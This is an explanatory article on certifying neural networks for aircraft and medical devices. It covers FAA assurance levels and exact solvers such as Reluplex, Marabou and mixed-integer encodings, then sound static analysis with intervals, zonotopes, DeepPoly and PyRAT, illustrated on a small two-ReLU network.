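# Combining exact verification and sound static analysis to certify neural networks in aviation and medical devices

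## What does certifying a neural network involve?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose parameters are learned from example data rather than set by a programmer. Neural network verification means trying to prove that this function obeys a stated rule for every input in some range. Most of the work uses one of two kinds of technique. Exact symbolic methods turn the network and the rule into logical or arithmetic constraints and, given enough time, return either a proof or an input that breaks the rule. Sound static analysis passes a set containing all possible values through the network and proves the rule if the resulting set satisfies it. Static analysis is usually much faster, but it sometimes can't determine whether the rule holds. Both techniques matter for aircraft and medical devices because manufacturers must convince a regulator that a product is safe before anyone uses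 it.

### The authority's finding

Certification is an authority's finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. The manufacturer, as applicant, assembles the evidence, and the authority judges it. For aircraft in the United States, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large passenger and cargo airplanes, describes one acceptable way to show that equipment complies with the general safety rule, but applicants may propose others. Meeting the circular's probability targets provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" for a finding of compliance.

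Machine-learning researchers also use "certification" in a narrower sense. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use it for provable guarantees about a network's individual decisions. An applicant can submit such a guarantee to an authority as one piece of evidence, but the authority still has to make its finding about the whole product.

How much evidence the FAA expects depends on how bad a failure could be. It sorts failures by their worst effect and ties each class to an acceptable probability. It also ties each class to a design assurance level, the grade that fixes how much development evidence a component needs (FAA documents often say "development assurance level"). The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), guidance for small airplanes, sets the two side by side. These are its values for primary systems in commuter airplanes, the strictest of its four airplane classes:

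| Class of failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the airplane | below 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to an occupant | below 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | below 10⁻³ | D |

Level E, at the bottom of the scale, covers software whose failure would not affect safety at all.

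The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), on electronic flight displays, classifies the loss of every airspeed display, including the standby, as catastrophic, so software that could cause it would typically belong at level A. The FAA lists public address systems among those that may have the potential for only minor failures, which puts their software at level D. The required level also depends on the type of airplane. In the same 2011 guidance, a catastrophic failure called for level A in a commuter airplane but only level C in a light single-engine one.

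In addition to a blank screen, the FAA classes as catastrophic a misleading airspeed on one primary display combined with a failed standby, since the crew may not be able to tell which display is correct. A neural network's failures are more like the misleading airspeed than the blank screen. The network produces a plausible but false number without any component breaking, and the same input will produce the same false number on every aircraft that carries the same software.

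Aviation practice treats such a fault as a development error, and assurance levels exist largely because of such errors. The FAA explains that engineers traditionally caught mistakes in requirements, design and implementation by testing a system exhaustively or inspecting it directly. For complex systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system states, or impractical because it requires too many tests. Applicants may then rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that errors have been found and corrected, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Medical device regulators make a comparable decision under their own rules and risk classes.

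### The network and the specification

Verification research has concentrated on feedforward networks with ReLU units. Information in such a network moves in one direction, through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result through the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, if h₀ is the input x, each hidden layer computes

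hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

The last layer is often a weighted sum with no ReLU. Training sets the weights Wᵢ and the constants bᵢ, which do not change afterwards, so the trained network is a fixed function f from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers.

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Nearly all the proofs discussed in this field have the form

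for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y,

where X is a region of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. For a network that recommends an insulin dose, X might be every combination of readings with blood glucose below some threshold, and Y the requirement that the dose be zero. For an image classifier the usual choice is local robustness. X contains every image that differs from one given image by no more than a stated amount, and Y contains the outputs that still give the original label the highest score. Most methods for neural networks go after one of these two goals, safe outputs or robustness to disturbed inputs, according to Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*.

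A proof is only as good as the written definitions of X and Y. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues reported in 2010 on a draft supplement to the standard for airborne software. They wanted applicants to show, by review or analysis, that the formal statement of a requirement is a conservative version of the informal one. They also warned that exhaustively verifying every listed requirement gives no assurance that the list is complete. This is a serious limitation for networks that process images, because nobody knows how to define, pixel by pixel, the set of all images that contain a runway. Local robustness is partly a substitute for that definition, but it covers only a small neighbourhood of one labelled image and gives no guarantee about a runway photographed in different weather.

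### Why tests cannot establish "for every x"

X normally contains infinitely many points, so testing cannot check them all. Brown and colleagues observed that, for avionics requirements in general, a finite set of test cases usually cannot verify a requirement that contains "always" or "never".

With ReLU networks it is easy to construct the bad case. Suppose a network with one input has passed every test on some list. Choose a gap between tested points, running from a to a + 2d, and add three neurons that contribute

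(c/d) · [ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − d) + ReLU(x − a − 2d)].

This extra term is zero outside the gap and rises to c in the middle of it. The altered network therefore gives the same output as the original on every test but differs by c at an untested point, and c can be arbitrarily large. Training can produce something similar by accident. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green.

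A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so a network has finitely many possible inputs, but even two input variables can give too many combinations to test exhaustively. There are about 2.1 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −1 and 1. Two such inputs give about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need over 140 years to test them all. Random sampling takes less computation, but it only supports a claim about how often the network fails. Around three billion independent trials without a failure would justify 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in a billion, provided that inputs in service follow the same distribution as the trials. A failing input could still exist.

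A test that fails is another matter. One input in X with an output outside Y refutes the specification.

### Sound, complete, undecided

A method is sound if every proof it reports is valid under its stated assumptions. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. When a tool returns neither within its limits, the result is undecided.

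Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that prints "undecided" for every question is sound but useless. Nobody could rely on a program that always prints "proved", even though it always gives an answer. The practical question for a sound tool is therefore how often it reaches an answer on networks of a realistic size.

Urban and Miné recall that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide correctness precisely for every ordinary program, so each tool must lack full automation, generality or completeness. Feedforward ReLU networks avoid this barrier because they contain no loops. If we fix which ReLUs pass their input through and which return zero, the network reduces to a linear function. There are finitely many such combinations, so a tool can be complete by checking them all. However, k ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ combinations, and the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm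 avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A complete tool can therefore still run out of time on a network that an engineer needs to verify.

A tool that is sound "under its stated assumptions" may be sound only for an idealised version of the program, such as one that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the actual computer rounds. Urban and Miné note that complete verifiers for neural networks typically have this limitation, and want tool builders to state such limits explicitly.

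Sound static analysis is a formal method, just as exact verification is. It rests on abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s as a theory of the sound approximation of program behaviour. Brown and colleagues list abstract interpretation as one of three categories of formal analysis, alongside model checking, which explores all possible behaviours of a model, and deductive methods such as theorem proving. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools of this kind, reports in *Relation to safety standards* that the published supplement, DO-333, has the same three categories. In both versions, an analysis must be sound to count as formal, but it need not be exact. Avionics developers already use abstract interpretation on conventional code. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, an analyser that checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors, with very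 few false alarms.

A toy example adapted from Urban and Miné shows how approximation can prevent an analysis from proving a true property. Suppose a variable only takes the values 1, 2 and 6, and an analysis records just the interval from 1 to 6. The analysis can prove that the variable never exceeds 10, but not that it never equals 4, because 4 lies inside the interval. The interval includes values that never occur but leaves out none that do, so an analysis built this way can miss a true property but cannot prove a false one. The two kinds of method therefore differ in whether they are exact or approximate, but both are sound.

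### A small network and three verdicts

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show both kinds of reasoning at work. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The two sums come from a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, but the output here is simpler than theirs. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.25, the sums are 0.75 and 0.25, so y = 1. At x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.25, both sums are negative, so y = 0. Each sum is positive at some points in the square of allowed inputs and negative at others, so no fixed linear rule can replace either ReLU in advance.

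The specification is that y ≤ 2.5 at every point of the square. In the notation above, X is the square and Y is the set of numbers no greater than 2.5. The two points just computed satisfy this bound, but we don't yet know whether all the others do. A verification tool can give three answers.

If the tool returns a proof, y stays at or below 2.5 everywhere in the square, including at points that no one will ever test. The proof does not extend to x₁ = 1.2 or show that 2.5 was the right limit. It also depends on the tool being sound. Urban and Miné point out that developers of static analysers generally establish soundness with pen and paper, so the argument may contain errors and the code may contain bugs.

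A counterexample is a specific pair (x₁, x₂) for which y exceeds 2.5. It requires much less trust, because the engineer can run the network on that pair and check the result. The engineer then has to find out whether such an input could occur in service. If it could, the network needs retraining or some protection around it. If it could not, X was too wide, and the engineer can narrow it, record the reason, and try again. A single counterexample does not show how many others exist.

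An undecided result is not evidence that the network is faulty. An exact method may have run out of time, or a static analysis may have produced an upper bound on y above 2.5, which leaves open whether y ever exceeds 2.5. The static analysis warning includes no failing input, so it is not a counterexample, though it is easy to misread as one. If the property holds, the warning is a false alarm. The engineer can allow more time, choose a finer approximation, cut the square into smaller pieces and check each one, or look for other evidence about the part that remains open. Until one of these succeeds, an applicant cannot present y ≤ 2.5 to an authority as proved.

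## How do exact symbolic methods check a network?

An exact symbolic method negates the property and then searches for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. The solver reports "satisfiable" if it finds one and "unsatisfiable" if it proves that none exists. These terms are easy to read backwards, because "unsatisfiable" is the good result and means that the property holds for every input.

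For the small network from the previous section, negating y ≤ 2.5 gives these constraints:

−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = a₁ + a₂ and y > 2.5

All of these are linear except the two ReLU equations. Without those, we could answer the question with linear programming, a standard and fast technique for solving sets of linear constraints. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle the ReLUs.

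### Solving the small network by cases

The simplest approach is to try every combination of signs. The lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 are the diagonals of the square of allowed inputs and cut it into four triangles. Inside each triangle both signs are fixed, so y is linear.

| Triangle | Signs | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Top | z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
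| Bottom | z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Left | z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum over the whole square is 2, so no input gives y > 2.5 and the property is proved. If the specification had been y ≤ 1.5, the same table would give a counterexample at (1, 1), where the sums are 2 and 0, so y = 2.

For a network with n ReLUs, this approach can require solving 2ⁿ linear programs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, observed that it works only for very small networks. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

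### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex is a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver. SMT solvers combine a search over cases with a specialised procedure for some branch of mathematics. Reluplex uses the simplex method for linear arithmetic. Simplex gives every variable a value so that all the linear equations hold, although some values may be out of bounds. It then moves an out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can change to bring it back, the constraints have no solution.

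Katz and colleagues extended this tolerance to the ReLUs. Each ReLU becomes a pair of variables, z for its input and a for its output, and the pair may temporarily break the rule a = max(0, z). Suppose the solver searches the small network for an input with y ≥ 2, which would refute y ≤ 1.5. One possible run, slightly simplified, goes like this:

1. Every variable starts at 0. Since y is too small, the solver raises it to 2, and raises a₁ to 2 to preserve y = a₁ + a₂.
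2. The linear constraints now hold, but a₁ is 2 while z₁ is 0. The solver repairs the pair by raising z₁ to 2.
3. The inputs must now add up to 2, so simplex moves both to their upper limit of 1.
4. This makes z₂ = 0, which agrees with a₂ = 0. Every constraint holds, and the solver returns (1, 1).

The solver never had to check the four sign patterns. Repair is less useful when no input satisfies the query, because each repair breaks another constraint. If the query is y ≥ 2.5, for example, the first ReLU supplies 2 at (1, 1), so the second would have to supply 0.5. Lowering x₂ to 0.5 fixes the second ReLU, but then the first supplies only 1.5.

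Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits the problem when the count reaches a threshold, which Katz and colleagues set at 5 after experiments. When z₁ ≤ 0, a₁ is zero and y equals a₂, which can't exceed 2 because x₁ − x₂ can't. Reluplex can rule out this case without checking the sign of z₂. When z₁ ≥ 0, it has to split again, and y equals either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂. Neither can reach 2.5, so Reluplex needs to check only three cases instead of four.

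The saving is much larger on bigger networks. Katz and colleagues worked with prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs, and often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed the state of the rest. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the split responsible. If the solver is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

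In a comparison on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Two general-purpose SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison did not test how quickly the tools prove that no solution exists. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their checks on rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

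### Marabou

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex and has since replaced much of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that, by default, uses a procedure called DeepSoI instead of Reluplex's repair steps. DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLU pairs are from obeying their rule (a pair with z = 0 and a = 1 is off by 1) and searches for values that bring the total to zero. A total of zero means the solver has found a genuine input. When the solver has to split, it chooses the ReLU it estimates will affect this total most.

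Engineering changes also matter when a proof needs hundreds of thousands of splits. Marabou 2.0 represents a split by changing a variable's bounds instead of adding an equation, which cut the simplex component's running time by more than half in its developers' measurements. It can divide a query among several processors, and its default method for networks with ten or fewer inputs is to divide the input ranges. It also tightens bounds by static analysis at each step of the search and can produce a proof certificate for a separate program to check.

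Wu and colleagues report that Marabou came second overall in the 2023 VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, and first among tools that run on ordinary processors. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests a new rule for choosing splits in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, and describes both as state of the art. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the same two tools to represent two different styles of solver. Marabou's use in both papers is good evidence that it remains a standard research tool, but not that it is the fastest.

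### The mixed-integer encoding

Another exact approach is to translate the whole problem for a mixed-integer solver, an optimisation program in which some variables must take whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron, meaning a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative within the region, an extra variable d that must equal 0 or 1. In the small network z₁ and z₂ both range over [−2, 2], so for each of them a = ReLU(z) becomes

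a ≥ z

a ≥ 0

a ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

a ≤ 2d

The constraints a ≥ z and a ≥ 0 keep the output from being too small. The two constraints that contain d keep it from being too large, and the value of d determines which of those two has any effect.

If d = 1, a ≤ z + 2(1 − d) becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z, this forces a = z, and since a ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. The remaining constraint, a ≤ 2, excludes nothing because z never exceeds 2. If d = 0, a ≤ 2d becomes a ≤ 0. Together with a ≥ 0, this forces a = 0, and since a ≥ z, z cannot be positive. The remaining constraint, a ≤ z + 2, excludes nothing because z never falls below −2. The four settings of d₁ and d₂ correspond to the four triangles in the table.

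Both 2s in the encoding come from the range of z, so the verifier must compute bounds before writing the constraints. A bound that is too narrow makes the method unsound. For example, if the encoding used a ≤ 0.5d on the wrong assumption that z₁ and z₂ never exceed 0.5, it would exclude every input that makes either sum larger than 0.5. The solver would then report y ≤ 1.5 as proved, although (1, 1) refutes it.

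A mixed-integer solver typically begins with a relaxation, a looser problem that contains every true solution, by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1. For the small network, the relaxed problem allows y to reach 3, so it cannot settle whether y ≤ 2.5. The solver then uses branch and bound, which fixes one d at 0 and at 1, bounds y again in each case, and splits further only where the bound is still above 2.5. Overly wide bounds on z keep the result correct but slow the solver because they loosen the relaxation. If the encoding had used −10 and 10 as the range of z, the first relaxation would have allowed y to reach 11.

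Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they computed bounds for all possible images instead of just the small region around the image being checked, the average time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds. Tight bounds also show that many ReLUs are always on or always off within the region, so those ReLUs need no d. This is largely why the method could verify properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs.

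Tjeng and colleagues found their verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a classifier. In the earlier comparison, by contrast, Gurobi timed out on every query that required case splitting. The two comparisons differed in their tasks and in the care taken over bounds, so neither shows that one approach is better in general. Wu and colleagues regard the two kinds of solver as complementary, and Marabou can optionally pass the encoded problem to Gurobi.

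### What NP-completeness says about cost

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a linear specification is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this property.

In their 2017 NP-completeness proof, Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that the proof did not show that such an input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Their certificate is instead the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given that list, only one linear program remains, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

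The hardness half of the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the puzzle is to make all of them true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

equals 1 if that clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network that adds up one such expression per clause reaches the total number of clauses exactly when the formula is true. The inputs must also be kept from taking values between 0 and 1, and the 2017 construction let some of these through. Sälzer and Lange's repair uses ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which for x between 0 and 1 equals ½ only at the two ends. They also showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and a single output.

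A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Proving a network safe means showing that no counterexample exists, so *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes verification as coNP-hard. A counterexample always has a short certificate, but a proof of safety may have to record an enormous number of cases.

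None of this determines how long a particular network takes to check. The worst case allows 2ⁿ sign patterns, but many of them may never occur. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 ReLUs, each ReLU draws one line across the plane, and 300 lines make at most 45,151 regions, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the number of regions that grows like w^(hd) for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most w neurons each. It also shows that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no algorithm can be much faster in the worst case than checking the regions one by one.

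Actual networks can be far easier to check than this. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers. If their 300 ReLUs are spread evenly over the layers, the upper limit is around 10⁵¹ regions, yet one of the hardest proofs that Reluplex completed on them took about 550,000 splits and 50 hours. Checking another property on networks of the same size took about five minutes per network on average. The size of the input region also matters. For one network and one starting point, Reluplex proved local robustness in 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01, and in about four hours when it could change by 0.1. An engineer can't predict the running time from the number of neurons and generally has to run the tool to find out.

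Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with at most four neurons per layer. They also consider a network whose output becomes its next input, as happens in effect when a controller acts repeatedly on the system it steers. If the number of steps is unlimited, whether such a network ever reaches a forbidden state is undecidable, so no complete method can exist for this problem.

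### Smooth activations

Everything so far depends on the ReLU consisting of straight pieces. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem stays in NP for any activation function built from straight pieces. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are curves defined with the exponential function, so fixing signs doesn't turn them into linear constraints.

No one knows whether a complete method, one guaranteed to finish with a correct answer, is possible for networks with activations such as sigmoid and tanh. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that this is equivalent to a still-unsolved question that Tarski posed in the 1950s. He asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Marabou 2.0 handles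 sigmoid and tanh by enclosing the curve in linear constraints and tightening them wherever the solver finds a solution that is not on the curve.

Allowing a small tolerance makes the problem solvable in theory. In Bournez and colleagues' version, the verifier must raise an alarm if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and must report safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. They show that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and other common smooth functions, even with six neurons per layer. Suppose outputs of 2.5 and above are forbidden and δ is 0.01. A report of safety still proves the network safe, because it rules out any output of 2.49 or more. But a network whose largest output is 2.485 may trigger a false alarm, so the engineer needs a design with some margin below the limit.

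## How does sound static analysis check a network?

Sound static analysis passes a set containing all of X through the network, one layer at a time, and checks whether the final set lies inside Y, whereas an exact method searches for a single bad input.

### Choosing the sets and the rules

The exact set of outputs can have an enormous number of pieces, so the analysis works only with sets of some simple shape. In abstract interpretation, the chosen family of shapes is called the abstract domain. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes the method. The designer picks a domain, encloses X in a set from that domain, and writes a rule for each kind of layer that turns an incoming set into an outgoing one. The outgoing set must contain the layer's true result for every point in the incoming set. If every rule meets this condition, the final set contains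 the network's output for every input in X.

Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, illustrates this with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.95, €3.65, €2.25 and €5.35, or €14.20 in all. Rounding each price up to a whole euro gives €16, so a shopper with €15 gets a false alarm. Rounding up to the next half euro takes slightly more work but gives €15, which shows that the shopper has enough. Rounding to the nearest euro is useless for a proof, even if it is accurate on average, because the total is sometimes too low. Here it gives €14, and a shopper with €14 would wrongly conclude that the money is enough.

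A method can also be sound for one type of network and unsound for another. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, examined a method that shrinks a network before analysis by merging neurons and replacing their weights with intervals. The method is sound for ReLU, but it fails on a tiny network with a "leaky" ReLU, which returns half of a negative input instead of zero. For one input, the original network outputs 1 and −0.5, but the merged network's two outputs can never have opposite signs, so its output set leaves out a true result.

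### Intervals

The simplest domain gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. Suppose z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ]. The upper bound of z takes uᵢ wherever wᵢ is positive and lᵢ wherever it is negative, and the lower bound does the opposite. For a ReLU whose input lies in [l, u], the rule is

ReLU([l, u]) = [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

The whole analysis costs about as much as running the network twice.

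In the small network, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2]. Each ReLU output lies in [0, 2], so y lies in [0, 4]. The true maximum of y is 2, but the analysis cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 because its upper bound is 4.

The error comes from the final addition. The ReLU rule is exact here, since each ReLU takes every value from 0 to 2. The first ReLU reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so they never reach 2 together, but two separate intervals don't record that the ReLUs share inputs. Lemesle and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which x lies in [−1, 1] and interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although it is always 0.

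### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs. The analysis writes every value in the network as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1:

v = β + α₁ε₁ + α₂ε₂ + … + αₘεₘ.

The same symbol can appear in the expressions for many neurons. A weighted sum of these expressions has the same form, so affine layers (weighted sums plus constants) lose no precision, and x − x is exactly 0. The analysis finds the range of v by adding up the absolute values of the coefficients and going that far on either side of β.

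A ReLU needs an approximation only if it is unstable, with l < 0 < u. Its output a then lies between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, the lower one passes through the origin, and the vertical gap between them is μ = −ul/(u − l). A new noise symbol covers the gap:

a = λz + μ/2 + (μ/2)ε_new.

In the small network, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. Both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = ½ and μ = 1, and

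a₁ = ½(ε₁ + ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₃

a₂ = ½(ε₁ − ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₄

y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄.

The ε₂ terms cancel, and y lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is better than the interval result but still above 2.5. The lower bound is worse, since a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative. Every unstable ReLU also adds a symbol, which slows the analysis of a large network. PyRAT, the analyser that Lemesle and colleagues describe, can merge symbols to limit this, but this loses some precision.

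### Linear bounds and backward substitution

DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related analyses, drop the requirement that the two lines be parallel. For an unstable ReLU they use

αz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the same as for zonotopes. The lower line is valid for any α in this range because a line through the origin with that slope never rises above the ReLU. DeepPoly uses α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the standard zonotope analysis, DeepPoly and CROWN are versions of one scheme with different lower slopes. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) treats DeepPoly and CROWN as equally precise.

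These analyses get their bounds by backward substitution. To find an upper bound on the output, the analysis writes it in terms of the last layer of ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then rewrites the ReLU inputs in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. For the small network the upper line is z/2 + 1, so

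y = a₁ + a₂

≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1)

= (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2

= x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The analysis replaces the inputs with numbers only in the last step. If it had used the bound a ≤ 2 for each ReLU at the start, x₂ would not have cancelled and the upper bound would again have been 4. With α = 0, the lower bound is 0, which is exact.

The remaining error comes from the upper line, which touches the ReLU only at z = −2 and z = 2. At the point (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ both equal 1, so the true output is 2. The line allows each ReLU to return 1.5, so the analysis allows an output of 3. In a deeper network, the analysis needs l and u for every ReLU to draw the lines, so it repeats the backward substitution for the neurons of each layer in turn. A loose bound in an early layer loosens the lines in later layers.

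### Optimised slopes and graphics processors

The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take a₁ − a₂ in the small network, whose true maximum is also 2. The negative coefficient calls for the lower line of the second ReLU, so

a₁ − a₂ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 − αz₂.

The upper bound is 3 with α = 1 and 2 with α = 0. DeepPoly's area rule does not help choose between these slopes, because both give the same area.

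Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can search for the best ones. α-CROWN does this with gradient steps, the same technique that trains networks. If it stops early, the bound is looser than it could be but still correct. Changing the slopes cannot improve the bound y ≤ 3, because that bound uses only the upper lines.

These calculations suit graphics processors, which can multiply by a layer's weights and then select lines according to sign for all the neurons in the layer at once. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, explain that researchers usually define an analysis one neuron at a time, but running it that way is far too slow when a layer has thousands of neurons. Their framework, which they tested with eight analyses on 32 networks, converts such definitions into operations on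 whole layers. A direct conversion without their optimisations was 30 times slower on average, partly because the arrays contain large blocks of empty entries.

### PyRAT

PyRAT is a current analyser that CEA, a French public research organisation, has developed since 2019. It came second to α,β-CROWN in the 2024 VNN-COMP. PyRAT first looks for an easy counterexample by trying random points and adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that break the property. It then analyses the network in several domains at once.

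Intervals are always among the combined domains, since they take little compute and are exact for a single ReLU. On the small network, intersecting the interval result [0, 4] with the zonotope result [−1, 3] gives [0, 3]. The gain is larger when the domains exchange bounds inside the network. Urban analyses a toy runway-overrun network with six inputs and twelve ReLUs. The difference between its two output scores must stay positive. Intervals bound this difference between −6171 and 5000, and a domain that tracks symbolic expressions does no better by itself. DeepPoly gives −1425 to 9072. Intersecting these ranges would still leave negative values. When DeepPoly shares its bounds with the symbolic domain at each step, the result is 670 to 5000, which proves the property.

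The way PyRAT poses the final question matters too. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with the property y₀ ≤ y₁ and these zonotope expressions:

y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁.

The ranges of y₀, [−7, 3], and y₁, [−3, 3], overlap, so they don't prove the property on their own. The difference y₀ − y₁ is 2ε₀ − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds. PyRAT adds a layer to the network to compute such differences.

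PyRAT also supports more precise zonotopes. A constrained zonotope adds the conditions a ≥ z and a ≥ 0 for each unstable ReLU, which remove the part of the band below the ReLU. Finding a neuron's range then becomes an optimisation problem. PyRAT gives each condition a non-negative multiplier. Any choice of multipliers yields a valid bound, so PyRAT can use gradient steps to find good ones, as α-CROWN does with slopes. A hybrid zonotope includes symbols that can only be −1 or 1. It represents every ReLU exactly, but computing the result requires a mixed-integer solver, so this domain is an exact method.

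Lemesle and colleagues counted how many properties PyRAT could prove in a single pass, with no splitting into cases:

| Networks | Properties | Proved with zonotopes | Proved with constrained zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 186 | 4 | 42 |
| LinearizeNN, 4 inputs | 60 | 3 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifier | 100 | 0 | 8 |

The zonotope pass checked all 186 collision-avoidance properties in 27 seconds, and the constrained version took 137 seconds. Hybrid zonotopes proved only 22 within the time limit. PyRAT proved 138 of the 186 once it also split the input region, so most of the properties left undecided were true. A single pass is therefore fast but usually too imprecise for properties that cover a large region.

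### The convex relaxation barrier

There is a limit to what better lines can achieve. For one unstable ReLU, the tightest convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains its graph is a triangle:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Intervals, zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN all use this triangle or a looser relaxation. To find the limit of such analyses, Salman and colleagues used the full triangle at every neuron and solved the resulting linear programs exactly, both for the intermediate bounds and for the final answer. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the range of its own input, can give tighter bounds. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier and proved that it also applies to a family of methods based on the dual optimisation problem.

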